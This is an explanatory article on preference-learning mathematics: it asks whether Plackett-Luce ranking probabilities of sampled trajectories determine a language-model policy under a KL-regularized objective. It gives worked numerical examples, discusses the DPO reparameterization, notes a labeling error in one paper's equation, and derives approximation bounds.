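# Do Plackett-Luce rankings of sampled trajectories determine the policy, and which preference objectives recover it?

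## Policies, scores and rankings

The Plackett-Luce model takes a set of items, each with a numerical score, and assigns a probability to every possible ranking of them. Items with higher scores tend to rank higher. Statisticians apply it to elections, motor races and consumer surveys. Researchers who train language models use it to rank several outputs sampled for one prompt, scoring each output by how much more probable the trained model makes it than an earlier version of the model did. The ranking probabilities therefore depend on the trained model's output probabilities. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *AutoTool*, a paper on training language models to choose among many external tools, that someone who knew every ranking probability could also work out the model. They use this result to justify a training loss.

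A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, in light of the prompt $x$ and everything it has written so far. The product of these probabilities along a complete output is the probability of that output:

$$\pi(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(\tau_t \mid x, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_{t-1}).$$

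The complete output $\tau$ is a trajectory. The model's policy, $\pi$, is the distribution over all trajectories that it defines for each prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses the word in the same sense, for a map from prompts to distributions over responses. Single trajectories have tiny probabilities. For example, a 200-token answer whose every token had probability 0.9 would have a probability below one in a billion. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum.

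A trajectory can include tool output as well as text the model generates. Zou and colleagues build theirs from three kinds of step: reasoning, selecting a tool, and calling the tool and reading its output. Because the tool produces this output, its probability given the call is the same under every policy. These factors therefore cancel in the ratio of two policies' probabilities for a trajectory, leaving only the probabilities of the model's own tokens.

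### The training goal and its solution

Training starts from a fixed earlier policy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ (many papers write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$), and a reward $R(x,\tau)$, a number that grades each trajectory. For Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the reward stands for whatever lies behind people's preferences between answers. Zou and colleagues compute theirs from the tool-selection steps of a trajectory, adding a grade for the reasoning behind each choice to a mark for whether the chosen tool led to a correct answer. The goal is the same in both cases, namely the policy that maximises

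$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[R(x,\tau)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}\big), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})$ over trajectories drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference. Raheja and Pochhi point out that without this penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single trajectory with the highest reward. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the penalty: a learned reward is reliable only on outputs like those it was fitted to, and the penalty keeps the policy near them.

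This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work in reinforcement learning. Define, for each prompt,

$$Z(x) = \sum_{\tau} \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)\, e^{R(x,\tau)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)\, e^{R(x,\tau)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, so $\pi^*$ is a genuine policy. Taking logarithms of its definition and solving for the reward gives

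$$R(x,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this expression for $R$ into $J$. The terms in $\pi_{\text{old}}$ cancel, and what remains is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$, the target policy, is the unique maximiser. This argument assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution over trajectories. A real network cannot represent every such distribution, and no policy can change the probabilities of a tool's random results, so the target may be unattainable in practice.

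The formula for $R$ matters more for what follows than the formula for $\pi^*$. It splits the reward into two parts. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of policy probability over reference probability, the log-ratio score, which for any policy $\pi$ is

$$s_\pi(\tau \mid x) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(\tau \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)\big].$$

The other part, $\beta \log Z(x)$, depends on the prompt but not on the trajectory. It is hard to compute because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every output the model could produce.

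For example, suppose a prompt asks for a calculation and only three trajectories are possible: in A the model answers from memory, in B it searches the web, and in C it runs code. Let $\beta = 1$.

| Trajectory | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Target probability | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
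| C | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 2$, and halving it gives the target. Each score is the reward minus $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Trajectories A and B are equally probable under the target but have different scores, because the score measures change from the reference, under which A is twice as probable as B.

### From scores to rankings

The Plackett-Luce model fills the places of a ranking from first to last. At each stage it picks among the items still left, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If $\sigma(i)$ is the item in place $i$, the probability of the whole ranking is the product over the stages:

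$$P(\sigma) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{s_{\sigma(i)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{N} e^{s_{\sigma(j)}}}.$$

The last factor is always 1, since only one item remains for the last place. *Follow the Winners* (2026), a paper on reinforcement fine-tuning, uses the same model for a batch of sampled trajectories and allows any positive weight in place of the $e^s$ in the formula above.

Take the three trajectories with their rewards as scores. The exponentials are 1 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. The probability of the order C, B, A is then

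$$\frac{4}{4+2+1} \times \frac{2}{2+1} = \frac{8}{21} \approx 0.38.$$

The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other five orders: 0.23 for B, C, A; 0.19 for C, A, B; 0.10 for A, C, B; 0.06 for B, A, C; and 0.05 for A, B, C. The least likely order, which puts the guess from memory first and the code last, still occurs in about one in twenty rankings. The model is a distribution over orders, so a single order drawn from it is weak evidence about the scores.

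With only two items the product has one factor that is not 1, and the model becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\tau \text{ above } \tau') = \frac{e^{s(\tau)}}{e^{s(\tau)} + e^{s(\tau')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(\tau) - s(\tau'))}}.$$

The probability that B beats A depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 2/3 here, and it would still be 2/3 if the rewards were 100 and 100.69.

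Adding a constant $c$ to every score also leaves the probabilities of rankings of any length unchanged, because at each stage the numerator and every term of the denominator gain the same factor $e^c$, which cancels. In the toy case, the log-ratio scores have exponentials 0.5, 1 and 2 in place of 1, 2 and 4, and the order C, B, A has probability $\frac{2}{3.5} \times \frac{1}{1.5}$, which is $\frac{8}{21}$ again. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. Doubling them turns the exponentials 1, 2 and 4 into 1, 4 and 16 and raises the probability of C, B, A to 0.61. The choice of $\beta$ therefore affects the ranking probabilities for a given policy.

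Zou and colleagues write the ranking model in two ways. The main text uses rewards as the scores, while the proof uses the log-ratios of a policy. At the target policy, the reward and the log-ratio score differ only by $\beta \log Z(x)$, so by the invariance the two versions give identical probabilities. For a policy still in training, they generally give different probabilities, and training has to remove this difference.

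### Where the model came from

The two-item model came first. Ernst Zermelo worked it out for chess in the late 1920s, and, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from his choice axiom, which states that the odds of picking one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. Hamilton and colleagues show that the axiom holds exactly when every option has a positive strength and the chance of picking it is its strength divided by the total strength of the options available. The strengths are unique up to a common multiplier, which corresponds to the earlier additive constant in the scores because strength is the exponential of score.

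Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined a distribution over all orderings of a set of items and applied it to voting data. Pendergrass and Bradley had published the three-item case in 1960, according to Hunter (2004) in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. Hunter also shows that the full ranking model and Luce's axiom are equivalent, provided a ranking is treated as a series of choices, first of a winner, then of a winner among the remaining items.

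In all this work the scores were free parameters, one per item, and statisticians removed the spare constant by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual conventions, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to set one item's score to zero. Rafailov and colleagues instead wrote the scores in terms of a policy. They assumed that people's preferences follow a Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model with the reward as score, and they replaced the reward by its log-ratio form. The incomputable $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels, leaving preference probabilities that involve only the target policy and the reference. Their training method, DPO, uses this formula to fit a policy to preference data without first fitting a separate reward model.

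### Rewards with the same rankings and the same target

Because of this cancellation, rankings cannot be used to distinguish a reward from the same reward plus a constant, which may leave something that matters for training undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues address this by grouping rewards into classes, where two rewards are equivalent if their difference is some function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone. The constant can therefore vary between prompts but must be the same for every trajectory of a given prompt.

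Equivalent rewards give the same ranking probabilities, by the cancellation already shown, and the same target policy. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies every term $\pi_{\text{old}}\, e^{R/\beta}$ and the normalising constant $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. For example, raising every grade for a hard prompt by ten points changes neither the ranking probabilities nor the target policy. The part of the reward that the rankings leave undetermined therefore has no effect on the target policy.

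Log-ratio scores also fix the constant, which Fang and colleagues' conventions choose arbitrarily. Provided the reference policy gives every trajectory a positive probability, Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class contains exactly one reward that is the log-ratio score of some policy. Existence follows from the formula for $R$, because subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class leaves the log-ratio score of its target policy. For uniqueness, suppose two policies had log-ratio scores that differed by $f(x)$. One policy would then be the other times $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and since both sum to one, the factor must be 1. In the toy case, this unique reward is in the last column of the table, with scores of −0.69, 0 and 0.69. If all three scores were shifted by the same nonzero amount, the probabilities they imply would no longer sum to one, so they would not belong to a policy.

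### Three separate questions

Even if the rankings determine the policy, training on them may not find it. Concluding that it does involves three successive claims, and each can fail while the one before it holds.

A policy is identifiable if it is the only policy compatible with the exact probabilities of what one observes. Identifiability depends only on the model, not on any data set or algorithm. The theorem of Zou and colleagues is about identifiability.

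Ideally, the intended policy is the only minimiser of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. This can fail even when the model is identifiable. Hunter fitted Plackett-Luce strengths to the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, in which four of the 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered. Exact ranking probabilities would have determined these drivers' strengths, but with only one season's results the likelihood keeps rising as those strengths shrink towards zero, so no best estimate exists. Hunter had to drop the four drivers. Language-model training has the same problem whenever the data contain one observed order per prompt and no probabilities.

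Finally, training has to reach the optimum. For the remaining 83 drivers, the likelihood has a single peak and curves downward everywhere, which should make it easy to maximise. Even so, the standard Newton-Raphson method took steps that lowered the likelihood, until Hunter added a fallback for them. The objective for training a neural network doesn't have this convenient shape. Raheja and Pochhi also observe that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, so a run that stops early, as real runs do, may have drifted from the reference in ways that the formula for $\pi^*$ rules out.

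## Why equal ranking probabilities force equal policies

Theorem 2.1 of Zou and colleagues compares two policies, the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the target policy, $\pi^*$. It states that they are equal if and only if they give the same probability to every ranking of every finite set of trajectories:

$$\pi_\theta = \pi^* \iff P_{\pi_\theta}(\sigma) = P_{\pi^*}(\sigma) \quad \text{for all } \sigma,\ \mathcal{T} \text{ and } x.$$

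Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a finite set of trajectories for the prompt $x$, $\sigma$ is an ordering of that set, and $P_\pi$ is the Plackett-Luce model whose scores are the log-ratio scores $s_\pi$. Equal policies have equal ranking probabilities because the policy determines the scores. The converse is more informative because it rules out two different policies with the same ranking probabilities.

### The proof

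Suppose the two policies have the same ranking probabilities. Zou and colleagues begin with sets of only two trajectories, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, for which the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Dividing the probability of one order by the probability of the other gives the odds:

$$\frac{P_\pi(\tau \text{ above } \tau')}{P_\pi(\tau' \text{ above } \tau)} = e^{s_\pi(\tau) - s_\pi(\tau')}.$$

The odds are the same under both policies, so their logarithms are too:

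$$s_{\pi_\theta}(\tau) - s_{\pi_\theta}(\tau') = s_{\pi^*}(\tau) - s_{\pi^*}(\tau').$$

This holds for every pair. Now fix one trajectory, $\tau_0$, and use it as $\tau'$ each time. Rearranging gives, for every $\tau$,

$$s_{\pi_\theta}(\tau) = s_{\pi^*}(\tau) + C, \qquad C = s_{\pi_\theta}(\tau_0) - s_{\pi^*}(\tau_0).$$

The constant $C$ may vary between prompts, but it is the same for all trajectories of one prompt. Rankings alone cannot take the argument any further, because such a constant never affects them. The remaining steps use the fact that the scores come from policies. Writing the scores out and dividing by $\beta$ gives

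$$\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x) = \log \pi^*(\tau \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x) + C/\beta.$$

The reference policy appears on both sides and cancels. Exponentiating leaves

$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = e^{C/\beta}\, \pi^*(\tau \mid x),$$

so one policy is a fixed multiple of the other. Both sum to one over all trajectories, and summing the two sides gives $1 = e^{C/\beta}$. Hence $C = 0$ and the policies are equal.

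The proof ranks at most two trajectories at a time, so it works even when there are infinitely many and no single ranking could cover them all. The last step requires the probabilities of complete outputs to add up to one. This fails if the model has some chance of writing forever, though in practice a length limit prevents that.

### What the proof uses

The proof uses neither the optimality of $\pi^*$ nor the reward, so it holds for any policy in place of $\pi^*$. For a given $\beta$ and reference policy, two different policies therefore always differ in some ranking probability. The optimality of $\pi^*$ matters only for the separate question of how anyone could know the target's ranking probabilities.

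The second half of the argument is the uniqueness proof from Rafailov and colleagues' DPO paper, which uses the same summing step. The new theorem adds the Bradley-Terry step before it, so the argument starts from ranking probabilities instead of scores. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, use the summing step for probability distributions in general. They also prove a converse. Given a reference distribution, every bounded function is, up to an additive constant, the log-ratio of exactly one distribution to that reference. Every bounded set of scores therefore corresponds to some policy.

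The proof also uses far less information than the theorem assumes. Comparisons with the one fixed trajectory $\tau_0$ are enough. If $o(\tau)$ is the odds that $\tau$ ranks above $\tau_0$, with $o(\tau_0) = 1$, then the policy is

$$\pi(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)\, o(\tau)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_{\tau'} \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau' \mid x)\, o(\tau')^{1/\beta}}.$$

The formula follows from $s_\pi(\tau) - s_\pi(\tau_0) = \log o(\tau)$, which makes the ratio of policy to reference proportional to $o(\tau)^{1/\beta}$. With $n$ possible trajectories, a policy has $n - 1$ free probabilities because they must sum to one, and the formula uses $n - 1$ odds. These odds determine all the other ranking probabilities. Zou and colleagues, for example, sample eight trajectories for each question. Eight trajectories have 40,320 possible orders and 28 pairs, but seven comparisons with a fixed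 trajectory determine the probabilities of all the orders.

The rankings determine the policy but not the network's weights. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that when a model turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, as language models do, different parameters can give the same policy. The DPO loss depends on the parameters only through score differences between compared responses, so no amount of comparison data could distinguish such parameters.

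Two networks with the same policy behave the same way, choosing each token with the same probabilities at every point that an output can reach. This is because the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that begin with it. The probability of the next token is the sum for the text with that token added, divided by the sum for the text alone.

### An example with four trajectories

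Suppose a prompt has four possible trajectories, A to D, and $\beta = 1$. The rewards are logarithms of whole numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Trajectory | Reference probability | Reward | Target probability | Target ÷ reference | Top-1 probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | ln 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | ln 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | ln 4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

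Multiplying each reference probability by its exponentiated reward gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and dividing these by their sum, 2, gives the target probabilities. The last column is the probability that each trajectory comes first in a ranking of all four. Since $\beta = 1$, the exponential of a log-ratio score is the target probability divided by the reference probability. These ratios sum to 5, and dividing each by 5 gives the top-1 probabilities.

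Now go backwards. Someone who knows the reference policy and the top-1 probabilities, but neither the rewards nor the target, can multiply the two columns together:

$$0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04, \quad 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06, \quad 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06, \quad 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04.$$

The products sum to 0.2, and dividing by 0.2 gives the target probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Comparisons with A alone are also enough to recover the target. The odds of ranking above A are 2 for B, 3 for C and 4 for D. Multiplying these odds, with 1 for A itself, by the reference probabilities gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and dividing by their sum of 2 gives the same target. For other values of $\beta$, the top-1 probabilities or the odds must be raised to the power $1/\beta$ before multiplying.

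The most probable trajectories do not rank highest. The target gives B a probability of 0.3 and D only 0.2, yet D ranks above B two times in three because training doubled D's probability and left B's unchanged. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise describes DPO's preference decisions as comparisons of policy-to-reference ratios instead of raw policy probabilities. A DPO-trained model can therefore match a person's preference for D over B and still produce B more often.

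The same rankings would give a different policy under a different reference. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a "BT-optimal" policy without any reference, by exponentiating each reward and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the example this policy is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the same as the top-1 column. The recovery formula gives this policy when $\beta = 1$ and the reference makes all four trajectories equally probable. Both policies are correct for their own reference, so ranking probabilities without a reference policy do not determine which trajectories the model will produce most often.

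### Two definitions of the policy's ranking

The theorem is about the ranking that a policy "induces", so it matters which of the paper's two versions of the ranking model defines that ranking. Shortly before the theorem, Equation 7 of Zou and colleagues uses the rewards and gives the induced ranking of the trained policy as

$$P_{\pi_\theta}(\sigma \mid \mathcal{T}) = \prod_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\exp\big(R_{\text{tool}}(\tau^{\sigma(j)})\big)}{\sum_{l=j}^{N} \exp\big(R_{\text{tool}}(\tau^{\sigma(l)})\big)}.$$

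The trained policy appears on the left side but not on the right. The reward $R_{\text{tool}}$ is the average grade of the tool-selection steps in a trajectory, so it depends on what the trajectory contains and not on the probability the policy assigns to it. Although the policy affects which trajectories are sampled in training, the theorem compares two policies' rankings of the same given set, so sampling does not make the right side depend on the policy.

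The theorem is false if its ranking probabilities are computed with Equation 7. Every policy would then have the same ranking probabilities as the target, so the condition on the right of the theorem would always hold, even though the policy usually differs from the target. The reference policy in the four-trajectory example is a counterexample. It differs from the target, but Equation 7 gives both the top-1 probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

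The appendix fixes this in Equation 9, which opens the proof, by replacing the reward with the log-ratio score $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})$, so the ranking now changes with the policy. Under the reference policy, every trajectory scores zero, so all 24 orders of A, B, C and D are equally likely and each trajectory has a top-1 probability of 0.25. Only the target policy has top-1 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4; a policy halfway between the reference and the target, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15, has top-1 probabilities of about 0.17, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.33.

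Equations 7 and 9 agree for the target policy because its scores are the rewards minus a constant. Equation 7 therefore correctly describes the target's ranking but has the wrong policy on its left-hand side. The agreement requires the factor $\beta$ in Equation 9. Without it, the scores would be plain log-ratios, and the target's ranking would match one built from $\exp(R_{\text{tool}}/\beta)$ instead.

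Once Equation 7 is relabeled with the target policy, the theorem is more useful than its proof suggests. Equation 7 can be calculated from rewards alone, without knowing the target policy or $Z(x)$, because the optimality of $\pi^*$ links the target's scores to the rewards. Equation 9 can be calculated from the policy in training. If the two equations agree on every pair of trajectories, the policy in training is the target. The labeling error does not affect the proof, but it matters for anyone implementing a ranking loss, because a loss that scored trajectories by Equation 7 alone would not depend on the policy in training.

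### The conditions

Recovering a policy from its rankings requires knowing the exact ranking probabilities, $\beta$, and the reference policy. The comparisons must also reach every trajectory, and the policy must assign zero probability wherever the reference policy does.

If trajectory A is compared with B, and B with C, the score difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so A and C need not be compared directly. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the responses as points in a graph and the comparisons as links between them, and shows that equal score differences along the links leave one unknown constant for each connected part. If the whole graph is connected, the requirement that the policy's probabilities sum to one determines the single constant. With several connected parts, that one requirement cannot determine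 all the constants, so the policy is not identifiable.

The theorem holds for any $\beta$ and reference, as long as the rankings of both policies use the same ones, because they cancel in the proof. Calculating a policy with the recovery formula requires knowing their values. In the example, someone who took $\beta$ to be 0.5 when it was 1 would square the odds and get 0.08, 0.24, 0.36 and 0.32 instead of the target.

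Zou and colleagues assume that the reference policy is positive on the support, the set of trajectories that can occur. Without this condition, the last step of the proof fails. Suppose the reference gives D zero probability and A, B and C positive probability. One policy gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0.1, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.5. The second policy's probabilities for A, B and C are half the first's, so both policies give the same ranking probabilities for those three. D has no finite log-ratio score under the second policy, so the model cannot rank it in the usual way, and the rankings of A, B and C don't show that the second policy puts half its probability on D.

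The target policy never gives positive probability to a trajectory that the reference rules out, because the KL penalty would then be infinite. A policy in training might do so if the reference blocks some tokens completely. The reverse case is less of a problem. If the policy gives zero probability to a trajectory that the reference allows, that trajectory never ranks above one with positive probability. Its odds are then zero, and the recovery formula correctly returns zero, provided that $\tau_0$ has positive probability.

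### When the probabilities are only approximately equal

In practice no one knows ranking probabilities exactly, and two policies will never match perfectly. How close are two policies whose rankings nearly agree?

The effect of an error in a preference probability depends on how the error is measured. When one preference probability is near 0 or 1, a small change in it can greatly change another. Suppose A ranks above B with probability 99%, and B above C with probability 1%. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, 99 times 1/99, so A ranks above C half the time. Raising the first probability by half a percentage point, to 99.5%, raises its odds from 99 to 199, and the probability that A ranks above C rises by 17 points, to 67%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) proves that for any given factor, there are preference probabilities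 at which a small change in one is amplified in another by more than that factor. The result covers both Bradley-Terry and longer Plackett-Luce rankings, although the paper finds the longer rankings more robust.

Log-odds avoid this difficulty because they add up along a chain of comparisons, and so do the errors in them. Let $p$ and $q$ be two policies with the same $\beta$ and reference. For any pair of trajectories, the log-odds under $p$ minus the log-odds under $q$ is

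$$\beta \left[ \log \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)} - \log \frac{p(\tau')}{q(\tau')} \right],$$

since the reference cancels. Suppose this difference is never larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Both policies sum to one, so $p$ cannot be greater than $q$ everywhere, and there must be some trajectory $\tau'$ with $p(\tau') \le q(\tau')$. The second logarithm is then zero or negative, which means that the first is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$, for every $\tau$. Exchanging the roles of $p$ and $q$ gives the matching lower bound, so

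$$e^{-\varepsilon/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon/\beta} \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ recovers the exact result. If only the comparisons with a fixed trajectory agree within $\varepsilon$, two other trajectories can have errors of $\varepsilon$ in opposite directions, and the exponent becomes $2\varepsilon/\beta$. This minimal set of comparisons is enough for the exact result, but it gives a weaker bound when $\varepsilon > 0$.

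A similar bound holds for the probability of sets of trajectories, such as all those that reach the right answer. The Hilbert metric between two distributions is the largest value of $\log(p/q)$ minus the smallest, which here is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$. Cohen and Fausti prove that when the metric equals $H$, the two distributions differ by at most $\tanh(H/4)$ in the probability of any set, and that some pairs differ by exactly this much.

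Both bounds get worse as $\beta$ gets smaller. The next table uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a small error that changes a preference probability from 50% to 52.5%.

| $\beta$ | Range of $p/q$ for a single trajectory | Largest possible difference in the probability of a set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 to 2.72 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 to 7.39 | 0.46 |
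| 0.01 | 0.00005 to 22,000 | 0.99 |

The smaller values are realistic. Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default, 0.5 for summarising forum posts, and as low as 0.05 in one set of experiments. At $\beta = 0.1$, two policies whose pairwise log-odds never differ by more than 0.1 can still differ by 24 percentage points in how often they give a certain kind of answer.

The score is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, so a small $\beta$ turns large differences between policies into small differences between scores. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and only two trajectories are possible, both equally probable under the reference. If one policy produces the first trajectory 62% of the time and another produces it 38% of the time, the probability that it ranks first is 51.2% under the first policy's ranking model and 48.8% under the second's. Distinguishing such policies from observed rankings takes a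 lot of data. Even after 1,600 comparisons, an estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of 1.25 percentage points, about half the gap between the two.

The same thing happens when the ranking probabilities come from rewards. In the four-trajectory example, suppose the reward for C is 0.1 too high. The probability that C ranks above D rises from 43% to 45% for any $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the error raises the target probability of C from 30% to 32%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the correct target probabilities are 90% for D and 10% for C, and the error raises C's to 23%.

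These factors apply to whole trajectories. A factor of 2.7 spread evenly over 200 tokens is a change of only half a per cent per token, so two policies can be very similar at each step and still differ by this much over a complete output. Because the reward is given for the complete output, similarity at each step is not enough to show that a policy is close to the target. Zou and colleagues report no value of $\beta$ for their training, so we don't know how closely their model's rankings would have to match the target's for the two policies to be close.

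## What pairwise, top-1 and full-ranking probabilities each reveal

In the four-trajectory example, the top-1 probabilities and the odds against A gave the same target policy because every probability in a Plackett-Luce model comes from one set of scores. The exact pairwise probabilities determine the scores up to a constant, as do the exact top-1 or full-ranking probabilities. Each kind of probability can therefore be used to calculate the other two.

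Let $w_i = e^{s_i}$ be the strength of trajectory $i$. The probability that $i$ ranks first in a set is its share of the total strength, $p_i = w_i / \sum_j w_j$. Dividing $p_i$ by $p_j$ leaves $w_i/w_j$, and the logarithm of this ratio is the score difference. A common multiplier on the strengths has no effect, so the top-1 probabilities can themselves serve as strengths:

$$P(i \text{ above } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}, \qquad P(\sigma) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_{\sigma(i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{N} p_{\sigma(j)}}.$$

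In the example, A, B, C and D have top-1 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the order D, C, B, A has probability $0.4 \times \frac{0.3}{0.6} \times \frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.13$.

The top-1 probabilities can also be computed from the full-ranking or pairwise probabilities. The probabilities of the six orders that begin with D add up to 0.4, which is D's top-1 probability. The pairwise odds against A are 1, 2, 3 and 4 (counting A itself as 1), and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives all four top-1 probabilities.

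### Pairs inside a longer ranking

The pairwise formula for a contest between two items also gives the chance that $i$ lands somewhere above $j$ when a rater orders eight trajectories at once. One could prove this by adding up the probabilities of the half of the 40,320 orders that place $i$ above $j$, but *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a quicker proof that describes the ranking as a race.

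Give each item an independent random arrival time $T_i$ that follows an exponential distribution with rate $w_i$, so that $P(T_i > t) = e^{-w_i t}$. Stronger items tend to arrive sooner. Rank the items in order of arrival. The probability that $i$ arrives first is

$$\int_0^\infty w_i e^{-w_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-w_j t}\, dt = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},$$

which is the Plackett-Luce probability for first place. Exponential waiting times have no memory: an item that has not arrived yet has the same distribution of remaining time as it had at the start. After the first arrival, the race therefore begins afresh among the remaining items with the same rates, and second place again follows the Plackett-Luce formula. Repeating the step fills every place.

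Item $i$ ranks above item $j$ exactly when $T_i < T_j$. This doesn't depend on the other arrival times, so its probability is $w_i/(w_i + w_j)$, the same as if only those two items were ranked. In the earlier example, answering from memory (A), searching the web (B) and running code (C) have strengths 1, 2 and 4. C ranks above B in three of the six orders, with probabilities 8/21, 4/21 and 2/21, which add up to 2/3, or 4/(4 + 2).

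The same argument applies to larger subsets, so deleting some items from a Plackett-Luce ranking leaves a Plackett-Luce ranking of the others with unchanged scores. Taking the negative logarithm of each arrival time gives another form of the race, in which each item's total is its score plus independent Gumbel noise, and the highest total wins. Fang and colleagues credit this version to Yellott in 1977.

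### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. This is a probabilistic form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it lets us carry a score difference from one set of trajectories to another.

The standard objection is the red bus–blue bus problem. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. If the commuter doesn't care about the colour, the model gives all three options equal probability, so the car's share falls to one third. A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

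Rewordings of one answer resemble the two buses. Suppose A and B each have probability 0.5 under both the policy and the reference, and B then splits into two rewordings with probability 0.25 each. All three log-ratio scores are zero, so A's top-1 probability drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although the policy produces A as often as before. The recovery formula still recovers the policy's probabilities because it multiplies each top-1 probability by the reference probability, which is twice as high for A as for each rewording. Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds by definition for rankings computed from a policy, but it is an assumption about behaviour when human raters produce the rankings.

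### Equal information, unequal precision

The pairwise probabilities determine the probability of a full ranking, but multiplying them together gives the wrong answer. If three items A, B and C have equal scores, A beats each of the others with probability 1/2, so the product gives A a probability of 1/4 of beating both. The correct probability is 1/3, since each item is equally likely to come first. Yamashita and colleagues use this example to explain why they train on the joint probability of several comparisons.

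Multiplying pairwise probabilities gives the wrong probability for a full ranking because the comparisons are not independent. With three equally weighted items, if A has beaten B in the race, A probably arrived early, so its chance of also beating C rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The product of the pairwise probabilities for a complete order is 1/8, but the true probability is 1/6. The products for all six orders add up to only 3/4. Multiplying assigns the remaining 1/4 to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

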